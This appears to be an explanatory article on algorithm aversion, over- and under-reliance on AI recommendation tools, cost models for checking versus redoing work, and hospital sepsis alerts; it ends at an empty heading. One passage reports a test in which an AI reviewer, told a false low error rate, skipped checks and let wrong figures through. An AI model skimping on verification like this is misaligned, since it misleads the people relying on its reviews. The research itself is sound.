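# Why analysts redo work an AI tool has already done, and how the display of its reasoning affects use

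## What bypassing a recommendation means, and when redoing the work is the right choice

A recommendation tool is software that proposes a decision or answer, which a person may accept, change or ignore. Doctors, shop managers, security analysts and programmers all use such tools, and many of the newer ones run on large language models, which generate text and code. People often set the tool's answer aside and redo the work, sometimes even when the tool is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call one version of this algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. People also redo work for reasons that have little to do with aversion, and some of those reasons are good.

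In an ordinary case, an analyst at a company that sells through an online marketplace wants to know how many different products bought in November were returned. The analyst uploads the order file to an AI assistant and asks in plain English. The assistant writes and runs some code, then returns 5 with a sensible-sounding explanation of its steps. The analyst only half understands the code and can't tell from the screen whether 5 is right, so the analyst opens the file in a spreadsheet, filters for November orders that were returned, and counts 2 products.

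The order file and both numbers come from *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), where the story ends differently. The paper's hypothetical analyst skims the explanation and accepts the 5. The analyst learns that the assistant had counted units returned instead of distinct products only after comparing results with two colleagues who did the work by hand. Rebuilding the analysis would have been the right choice there. If the assistant had been correct, rebuilding it would have taken just as long and produced the same number as the assistant's, and the analyst could not have known beforehand which case it was.

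### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a person's attitude towards a tool, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's advice. The two are less closely linked than everyday speech suggests. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured both in 298 people who played the part of staff in a university support office. Each participant judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with the help of a simulated AI whose prediction was wrong for four of them. The correlation between the trust participants reported and the share of predictions they accepted was 0.25, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the differences in behaviour. Participants who rated their own knowledge of universities as poor reported less trust in the tool but followed it just as often. All the participants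 came from an online panel and their answers had no real consequences, so the exact figure may not apply to a workplace. Still, a staff survey full of complaints about a tool is weak evidence that the staff ignore it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also point out that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself, since the advice may be wrong. What matters is how the person's response lines up with the quality of the advice, which gives four possible outcomes:

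| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person did not follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. An override, a decision that differs from the tool's recommendation, can therefore be a mistake or can avoid one. Adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow, does not distinguish between the two. Raees and Papangelis give the example of someone who accepts everything an accurate system proposes. This person's decisions are mostly right, but the person has shown no ability to pick out bad advice. Most of what experimenters know about that ability comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments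 in the review. The other two used people with expertise in the domain or in AI.

The table records the final decision but not the time taken to reach it, so it can miss redone work. An analyst who ignores the tool, spends an hour on the calculation and arrives at the same number will appear to have followed the advice. A firm could therefore measure near-perfect adherence to a tool that has saved its analysts no time. Spillner and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they note that a high rate of agreement may only show that the person and the AI had the same first guess.

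The table also relies on hindsight. A person can have excellent reasons to doubt an answer that later proves correct, and someone who accepts a correct answer without checking it may have been lucky. A bypass was a mistake only if it was unreasonable given what the person knew at the time.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing

Let *w* be the cost of doing the task oneself, in minutes. Let *v* be the checking cost, the time and effort needed to find out whether the recommendation is right, and let *p* be the chance that it is right. Suppose for now that a check always gives the correct verdict. A person who checks spends *v* every time and, in the share of cases where the tool was wrong, does the task as well. The expected cost is

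*v* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

A person who ignores the tool spends *w*. Checking is the cheaper course only if *v* + (1 − *p*)*w* is less than *w*, which simplifies to

*v* < *pw*.

When a task takes 60 minutes by hand and the tool is right nine times in ten, checking the tool's answer saves time on average if the check takes less than 54 minutes. If the tool is right six times in ten, the limit falls to 36 minutes. A check takes far less time than either limit when the answer is easy to trace to its source. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. An analyst who reads an AI draft against the filings and corrects two wrong figures finishes in 34 minutes, almost an hour sooner than one who redoes the brief from scratch.

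Suppose that the only way to check an answer is to calculate it again in full. Then *v* equals *w*, and the condition *v* < *pw* fails for every tool that is ever wrong. Even if the tool is right 99 times in 100, the limit is 59.4 minutes and the check takes 60. The recalculation also supplies the answer, so the analyst does not have to repeat the work when the tool is wrong, but checking saves no time either. Improving the tool from 60% to 99% therefore does not change this analyst's choice between checking and redoing. The analyst can only accept the answer unchecked or do the work. The analyst with the order file was close to this position, because someone who cannot read the code has little to inspect except the data.

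In office work, whether reviewing an AI tool's attempt first saves time depends heavily on the tool. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, used the same formula but added the model's running time. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so reviewing first saves time only if the model succeeds more than about 27% of the time (109/404). GPT-4o's output was better than the human expert's in 12.5% of comparisons. At that rate, an expert who reviewed the output first and then redid the failures would have taken about 15% longer than one who never opened it. For GPT-5, whose output was better in 39% of comparisons, the same procedure would have been 1.12 times faster than working alone.

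Those models have since been superseded, and the measure was strict because it counted a model's output as a success only if graders preferred it to the expert's. Graders most often judged GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) puts that model's share of wins or ties at 84.9%. Using this looser figure as *p* and keeping the review time at 109 minutes reduces the expected time to about 170 minutes, compared with 404 for doing the task without AI. A professional who began ignoring AI drafts in 2024 may have been right to do so then, but may now be losing almost four hours per task.

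### Missed errors, the person's own errors, and what a mistake costs

The simple inequality assumes that checks never miss anything and that the person's own work is always right. It also leaves out the harm that a wrong answer does once it has gone out of the door. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a more general model in which a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to verify the result. Three further quantities are enough to state its main idea. Let *f* be the share of the tool's errors that the check catches, *h* the chance that the person's own work is right, and *L* the loss from a wrong answer that gets through, in minutes. If running the tool costs nothing, the expected costs are:

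- for redoing the task, *w* + (1 − *h*)*L*;
- for checking and redoing what fails, *v* + (1 − *p*)*fw* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *fh*)*L*;
- for accepting without a check, (1 − *p*)*L*.

When *f* and *h* both equal 1, the first two lines reduce to the earlier comparison. The numbers below are for the 60-minute task, with a 20-minute check that catches 80% of errors and a loss of ten hours for each wrong answer that goes undetected.

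| Tool right (*p*) | Own work right (*h*) | Redo | Check | Accept unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 60 | 36.8 | 60 |
| 60% | 100% | 60 | 87.2 | 240 |
| 60% | 90% | 120 | 106.4 | 240 |
| 90% | 80% | 180 | 46.4 | 60 |

In the second row, the simple inequality favours checking, since 20 minutes is well under 36, but redoing is better by 27 minutes once the errors that the check misses are counted. In the third row, the analyst gets one task in ten wrong, and checking is again the better choice. In the last row, the tool is more accurate than the person, which is the situation that gives algorithm aversion its bad reputation. Redoing is then worse than accepting the answer unchecked, whatever the size of *L*, because it takes an hour and produces more errors. High stakes are a good reason to do the work oneself only for someone who does it more accurately than the tool, or than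 the tool and a check together.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a worker's best choice is always manual work, delegation with verification, or delegation without it. The switch between these choices is abrupt. Suppose the perfect check from the earlier example takes 40 minutes. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the limit is 42 minutes and the person should check its work. At 65%, the limit is 39 minutes and the person should do the work by hand. Two colleagues with nearly the same opinion of a tool can therefore reasonably make opposite choices. When workers in the model believe the tool is 60% accurate but it is actually 65% accurate, a wider range of them do everything by hand. Whether a failed answer has to be redone from scratch matters much less, as reducing the effort of correction by a fifth left the results almost unchanged.

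They illustrate the model with one clinician from a public dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading succeeded if it matched the expert labels on all 14 findings. Across 38 cases, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. Readings took an average of 172.5 units of time without the AI and 116.8 with it. They attribute 106.7 of those 116.8 units to checking, which caught an estimated 9.3% of the AI's errors. Manual work comes out best for this clinician. The AI saved time, but the loss of accuracy outweighs that saving if a failed reading is counted as equivalent to more than about six times the time of an unaided reading. The example, which they present as an illustration, is thin evidence about clinicians because the percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases, and the estimated detection rate rests on a single extra success.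 It does show that a person can spend most of the original working time on checking and still catch few errors.

The model assumes that a check can miss a wrong answer but never reject a right one, which matters for under-reliance because real reviewers do both. If the 20-minute check also rejects a fifth of the correct answers, then at *p* = 0.9 it adds almost 11 minutes of unnecessary rework per task, and if the person's own work is fallible, some of those correct answers will be replaced by wrong ones. Lijo's model of checking makes the same assumption, so its conclusion that misplaced confidence wastes more time than misplaced doubt should be read with caution. In his example, a worker who underrates the tool's error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time later lost to errors, and one who overrates it by the same factor loses about 7. But his doubtful worker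 only checks for longer than necessary, and someone who throws the draft away can lose far more than 7 minutes.

The loss *L* can also differ between the employer and the worker. Huang and colleagues assume that the employer has more at stake in a correct result than the worker does, relative to the worker's effort, and conclude that workers delegate too much and check too little. The reverse is also possible. An analyst who will be blamed for a wrong figure and gets no credit for finishing early has a large personal *L* and a small personal *w*. Redoing the work is then sensible for the analyst, even if the employer would have preferred to save the hour.

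This assumes that the person knows *p*, which a new user does not. Redoing some tasks is one way to estimate it. In the example with a ten-hour loss, an analyst who never errs and has no quick way to check should accept answers without checking once the tool's error rate is below 10%. By Lijo's formula, it takes 29 correct answers in a row, all of them audited, to be 95% confident of that. If each audit is a full recalculation, the analyst will spend 29 hours on work that looks wasteful when each task is considered alone. When a check takes only minutes, the error rate must be far lower to justify skipping it. In Lijo's own example, it must be under 0.85%, which takes 352 error-free drafts to establish. Redoing work is therefore easier to justify in the first weeks than in the second year, provided that the person keeps count of the tool's errors.

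### Private information

A tool's average accuracy may also not apply to a particular task when the analyst has private information, meaning relevant facts that the tool lacks. The analyst with the order file might remember that the warehouse entered a batch of November returns under the wrong code. An assistant that read the file perfectly would still give a wrong answer, and the analyst would be right to reject it even if the tool had answered every previous question correctly. In the formula, this fact lowers *p* for this one task. If *p* falls to 10%, checking the tool's answer to a 60-minute task is worth at most 6 minutes of the analyst's time.

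Direct measurements of this effect are scarce. The closest evidence in *GDPval* comes from a variant of the benchmark in which Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. No professional in this experiment decided whether to override the model's work. But the result suggests that the main study's success rates overstate how well the tool would do in many real jobs, since the study's tasks came with full instructions and excluded work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people.

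Having information the tool lacks is a good reason to override its recommendation, but people can also use this as an excuse. Someone who says "I know this customer" may have a fact that changes the answer, or only a feeling of familiarity. Comparing overrides with later outcomes can help distinguish the two, and the results of such comparisons vary between workplaces. Someone who does have such a fact can often save work by giving it to the tool and asking again instead of starting over.

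### What a display of reasoning can change

Under the condition *v* < *pw*, there are two ways to make a tool worth consulting for a given task: improve its accuracy, which raises *p*, or make its output easier to check, which lowers *v*. In Lijo's model, a worker who judges the tool's accuracy correctly checks less as the tool improves, so errors get through at the same rate whether the tool is mediocre or good. Greater accuracy reduces these errors only when the tool is good enough to need no checking, whereas easier checks reduce them straight away. The result depends on an idealised curve for how quickly people find mistakes, and under other curves it holds only roughly.

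Showing the user how a model reached its answer belongs with the second remedy because it can lower *v* by pointing the reader to the step that needs checking. In the November example, if the display had shown that the assistant added up the quantity column, anyone who wanted a count of products would have seen the error in seconds. A long display may raise *v* instead, because it takes time to read. Letting a model reason for longer can raise *p*, as Patwardhan and colleagues found for two OpenAI models, but displaying that reasoning does not make the answer more correct.

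A display can also change what the person believes about *p*. If a user underrates a good tool, a clear account of its reasoning may correct the belief and prevent some needless rework. But the same account can persuade a user to accept a bad answer. Lijo tested the effect of a false belief on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the drafts were wrong 30% of the time and the reviewer was told 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. The test used one AI model with the costs written into its prompt, so it doesn't measure how people behave, but it does show a false belief about accuracy reducing checking when accuracy itself hadn't changed.

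How much a display can improve *v* depends on what it shows. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace that the user sees instead. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification the system produces once the answer is fixed. The student experiment by Spillner and colleagues used after-the-fact explanations. For each student, the software highlighted the three facts that agreed best with its prediction. It did this for all 15 predictions, so participants who saw explanations also saw three supporting facts for each of the four wrong ones.

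## Forecasters who dropped an algorithm after seeing it err

Users learn how accurate a predictive tool is partly by watching it work, and they will sometimes see it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which introduced the term, reports five experiments on how seeing a statistical model err affects people's choice between the model and a human forecaster.

### Betting against the better forecaster

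In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, including test scores, work experience and interview quality, then predicted how the student had ranked against classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and early career success. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same eight facts.

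The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. A third saw both sets of forecasts, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Two later experiments, with 1,446 online participants, used the same design but asked participants to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. In those experiments, the bonus depended on a single forecast and was at most $1.

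The model outperformed people in every experiment. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student forecasts and 90–97% larger in the airline passenger forecasts, and every group would have earned more by choosing the model. Yet participants who had seen it perform chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of participants who saw the human's forecasts alongside the model's, although 83% of those 741 people saw the model win. In three of the four experiments that compared the groups, even the people who had seen it win chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference was small enough to be chance. The reported test statistics imply that seeing both sets of results lowered the share who chose the model by about 40 percentage points in the first experiment and about 15 points in the larger airline experiment,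 where the model's lead was much wider.

This is a clear case of mistaken rejection. The model used the same facts the participants had, and rejecting it saved them no effort, because they had to enter their own forecasts either way. In the first experiment, choosing to be paid for their own forecasts instead of the model's reduced their expected bonus from $1.78 to $1.38. The mistake was more understandable in the group that had watched only the model, since they saw its errors but not how bad their own forecasts were.

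Outside the laboratory, the tool's lead over human forecasters is often less certain. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of the ten best AI forecasters and a team of ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026.

### Why the model's errors cost it more

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants in the first experiment estimated how often each forecaster would land within five percentiles of the truth, so their beliefs can be compared with the results.

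| What participants had seen | Expected success rate of the model | Expected success rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

Participants lowered their estimate of their own performance by 10 points after seeing their own results, and their estimate of the model's performance by 18 points after seeing the model's results. The contrast was sharper on a separate five-point confidence scale. Seeing the model perform reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that varied what people saw, while seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human in only one.

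The bottom row shows that everybody overrated both forecasters, so people who lowered their opinion of the model after watching it became more accurate. Their mistake was lowering their opinion of themselves by less. That does not fully explain their choices, because people who had seen both sets of forecasts still expected the model to do slightly better than they would. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

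The claim about "the same mistake" also goes a little further than the design. No participant watched a person and a model make one identical error. They watched runs of 10 or 15 forecasts in which the model's errors were smaller on average. The model also began with the higher reputation and so had further to fall. In the larger airline experiment, people without any practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. Among those who had watched the model, its figure was 15, and among those who had watched only themselves, their own was 8. Both had roughly halved. (The true figures were 6 and 2.)

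In every group in the airline data, participants thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Even among those who held that belief, seeing the model perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. These results contradict an older explanation, that people hold out for a perfect forecast and believe only a human could produce one. Because participants' expectations were so inflated, it is harder to dismiss the idea that people expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and drop it when it disappoints them. But in the smaller airline experiment, participants who had watched the model rated it against their expectations at an average of 2.99 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), so on the whole they did not report being disappointed.

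People may also stay with a human because they think humans improve. Participants rated people above the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice, with averages between 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings as an exploratory measure and did not test whether the beliefs drove the choice. If they did, the reasoning was poor, because nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts about students, and the airline task had only one paid forecast. Pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation, because in the last experiment seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

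### The right to adjust a forecast

All these participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Few workplaces impose that choice, and the same researchers found that people are much more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They knew beforehand that the available model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change its forecasts, 32% chose to use it. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

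A second experiment, with 816 online participants, allowed smaller adjustments. When participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. A change of two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so the participants were probably not seeking accuracy. Those allowed to change forecasts by two percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average.

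In both experiments, the people who could adjust made more accurate forecasts overall, because more of them used the model. The adjustments themselves often made its forecasts worse. The third experiment separates the two effects more clearly. About 800 people made a first round of ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned their average error, and then chose a method for a second round. The average errors in that round, in percentiles, were:

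| Method chosen for the second round | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment was not detectably less accurate than using the model alone. Free adjustment added about two percentiles of error but was still much more accurate than ignoring the model. People chose these methods themselves, so differences between the people may explain some of the gaps. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, free adjustment was also significantly less accurate than the model alone, while limited adjustment was not.

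After learning the average error in the first round of forecasts, more than 80% of each group kept using the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts, 30% then chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. This is encouraging evidence about use after errors, but these participants saw only an average, while the people who made forecasts about students in 2015 had seen each error individually.

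A tight limit on adjustments suits tasks in which the person has no information that the model lacks. Someone with private information may need to make a large change, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the limit could then reduce accuracy. People seem to want some say over any advice they know to be flawed, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust the forecasts by five percentiles raised the share who would use another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

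### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the opposite direction. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The researchers gave everyone the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

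The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On the photograph task, participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and predicted who would find whom attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academic researchers tried to guess the attraction result, they predicted, on average, that people would favour the human advice.

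The two sets of findings are consistent, since both teams found that people were willing to rely on an algorithm they had not yet seen fail. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from 2015 without showing anyone how the algorithm had performed. In that experiment, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's and 66% preferred it to their own. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either favoured it or split about evenly. Seeing an algorithm fail may not always put people off, however. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra from 1999 in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it err.

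People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. They would have been most accurate if they had adopted its answer almost completely, but they gave it an average weight of 0.34. In another test, 70 people who worked in US national security estimated a weight and made three forecasts about business and world events, and they gave little weight to advice from any source. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public who received the same advice. Because these experts discounted human advice too, the result seems to reflect confidence in their own judgement more than a dislike of algorithms.

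*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, suggests that the type of task also matters. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and think the task needs no personal treatment. They tend to favour AI for predicting a product's sales and to resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it performs well at both. On this account, a visible error could turn preference into aversion by making the tool look less capable.

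Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the task and with the label experimenters gave the AI, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often a product of how researchers study it. Such an average is little help in predicting whether a particular team of analysts will use a particular tool.

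### Advice that conflicts with experience

In a field study also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform responded to a new AI system that recommended where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own past experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something different. They copied their peers most when they were uncertain.

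These drivers may not have been making a mistake. The system aimed to make the whole platform more efficient, and a recommendation can do that but leave the driver who follows it worse off. A driver's memory of a particular district on a Friday night is also evidence, although a few trips are a small sample compared with the platform's data. Copying other drivers is harder to defend, since they may know no more than the person copying them. Liu and colleagues also found that drivers who had more experience, or for whom the recommendations had worked out well, copied less and followed the algorithm more. Seeing a tool's results can therefore increase its use if the results look good to the person using it.

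Good advice can look bad if the person has trouble carrying it out. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, 1,011 people ran a virtual kitchen and had to cope when the chef left. Some received a tip, which an algorithm had extracted from earlier games, to let the server cook two of the four burgers. The tip seemed wrong because the server was a slow cook, and only 24–48% followed it. When the tip was a more intuitive one from earlier human players, to let the server cook once, 83–88% followed it. Yet 19% of the people who received the algorithm's tip had found the best solution by the last round, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups.

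Lee and Sinchaisri analysed what 247 of the players who received an algorithm's tip wrote about it in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*. One player tried the tip once, finished in 41 steps (the minimum was 34), decided it was a bad tip and then took 38 steps in each of the three remaining rounds. Another ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time, then followed it and finished in 36 and 34. The first player blamed the tip for a result that came from fitting it badly into the rest of the plan. Giving up after one attempt was understandable but wrong, and the player had little to lose by trying again.

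### What brings people back

*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* summarises earlier experiments in which people judged algorithms less capable than humans of learning from mistakes. Evidence that an algorithm could learn made people trust it more and use it more often. In the same summary, people who did a series of similar paid tasks with regular feedback became better at judging the limits of their own ability and used the algorithm more often. Such practice addresses the problem seen in the 2015 experiments, where people lowered their opinion of the model but hardly lowered their opinion of themselves. Information alone has a more mixed record. *In Praise of Computation* reports that a significant number of people moved towards an algorithm after learning something about it, but a significant number did not.

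Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a remedy that adapts to how much the user currently trusts the tool. Doctors diagnosed 30 synthetic patients, choosing from four possible conditions for each. They gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise.

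Some of those rejections were reasonable. The doctors were right 74% of the time without help, and the AI was right 71% of the time. If a doctor is equally reliable on every case and errs independently of the AI, the best rule in a disagreement is to switch only when the AI's stated confidence is above 74%. That confidence was accurate and ranged evenly from 50% to 95%, so a doctor who followed the rule would reject about 46% of the correct diagnoses. This is only a rough benchmark, because real doctors know which cases they find hard, but it suggests that the 40% was reasonable and the 68% was well above a reasonable level. However, the doctors' levels of trust were not assigned, so those who distrusted the AI may also have differed from the others in skill or caution.

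The researchers randomly assigned doctors to groups of 20. One group saw a supporting explanation of three or four sentences, but only when a doctor's last trust rating was 4 or lower. The researchers also ran the experiment with members of the public who answered science questions, once with an AI whose stated confidence was accurate and once with an overconfident one. Across the three versions, explanations shown when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%. Under-reliance and over-reliance combined also fell, so people did not simply accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. This matters because the explanations were after-the-fact justifications. The researchers had a language model write one for every possible answer, so wrong diagnoses came with supporting arguments too.

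Showing the explanation every time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who are constantly shown explanations see so many misleading ones that they stop believing them. When trust was high, a note on why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10–23%.

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because users had to wait 15 seconds after the explanation appeared before they could decide. In a separate experiment on the science questions, researchers tested this only in part. Showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before its answer did not help when trust was low. A forced pause after the answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but the researchers did not try that pause on users with low trust.

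This method would be difficult to use at work because the participants learned the right answer within seconds and reported their trust after every case, and few professionals do either. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough to identify when it was low or high. An explanation also helps only people who still look at the tool's output, and people had already stopped reading some hospital alerts.

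## Hospital alerts that clinicians ignored and alerts they acted on

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. A clinician who ignores a warning usually carries on assessing the patient as if the tool were not there, rather than redoing its calculation. This saves time immediately and does harm only if the alert was right and nobody had already noticed the problem.

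### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) summarises that test.

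The researchers analyzed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

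### What a clinician learns from a week of alerts

Suppose a doctor receives alerts about 40 patients in a week, in the same proportions as in the Michigan data. About 35 of these patients do not have sepsis, and four of the five who do are already getting timely antibiotics. Only the alert about the remaining patient, whose treatment is late, is likely to change what the doctor does. Another ten patients with sepsis set off no alert.

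A doctor could reasonably conclude that an alert is weak evidence of sepsis. In the Michigan data, 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 5% of the others. That is about eight flagged stays for every case. The researchers estimated that clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one case if the system alerted once per patient. The number rose to 109 if they re-examined a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours. A doctor who did this for 40 high scores in a week would have about a 69% chance of finding no such case, assuming the scores are independent.

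Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows a long run of alerts that needed no action. It has two causes that are easy to confuse. Frequent interruptions wear people out, whatever the alerts contain. People also learn from experience that the next alert will probably be false, and with this model they would have been right. But someone who has stopped opening alerts may not notice if they improve.

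Still, ignoring every alert is harder to defend than it seems from the 12% figure. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. If each check takes five minutes, a clinician would spend a little over three hours to find one such patient. That might be a good use of time for a condition that can kill within days, although the time has to come from other patients. The estimate favors the model because it assumes only one alert per stay and that each alert came early enough to speed up treatment.

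Later work casts doubt on that last assumption. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggests that some of the health data the model uses reflects clinicians' own suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, so a model that uses such data may raise the alarm too late to help. Even a correct alert wastes the doctor's time if the doctor is already treating the patient. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only predictions made before a blood culture was ordered.

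The same article reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Acknowledging an alert is different from acting on it, so this is better evidence that staff ignored alerts than that they gave poor care. The 2021 validation measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded, so nobody can say how many of the ignored alerts deserved attention.

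Epic disputed the validation. A spokesperson said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated use of the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least two-thirds of cases, as it already did. Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level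 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the alerts may have deserved attention in one hospital and not in another.

### The revised model

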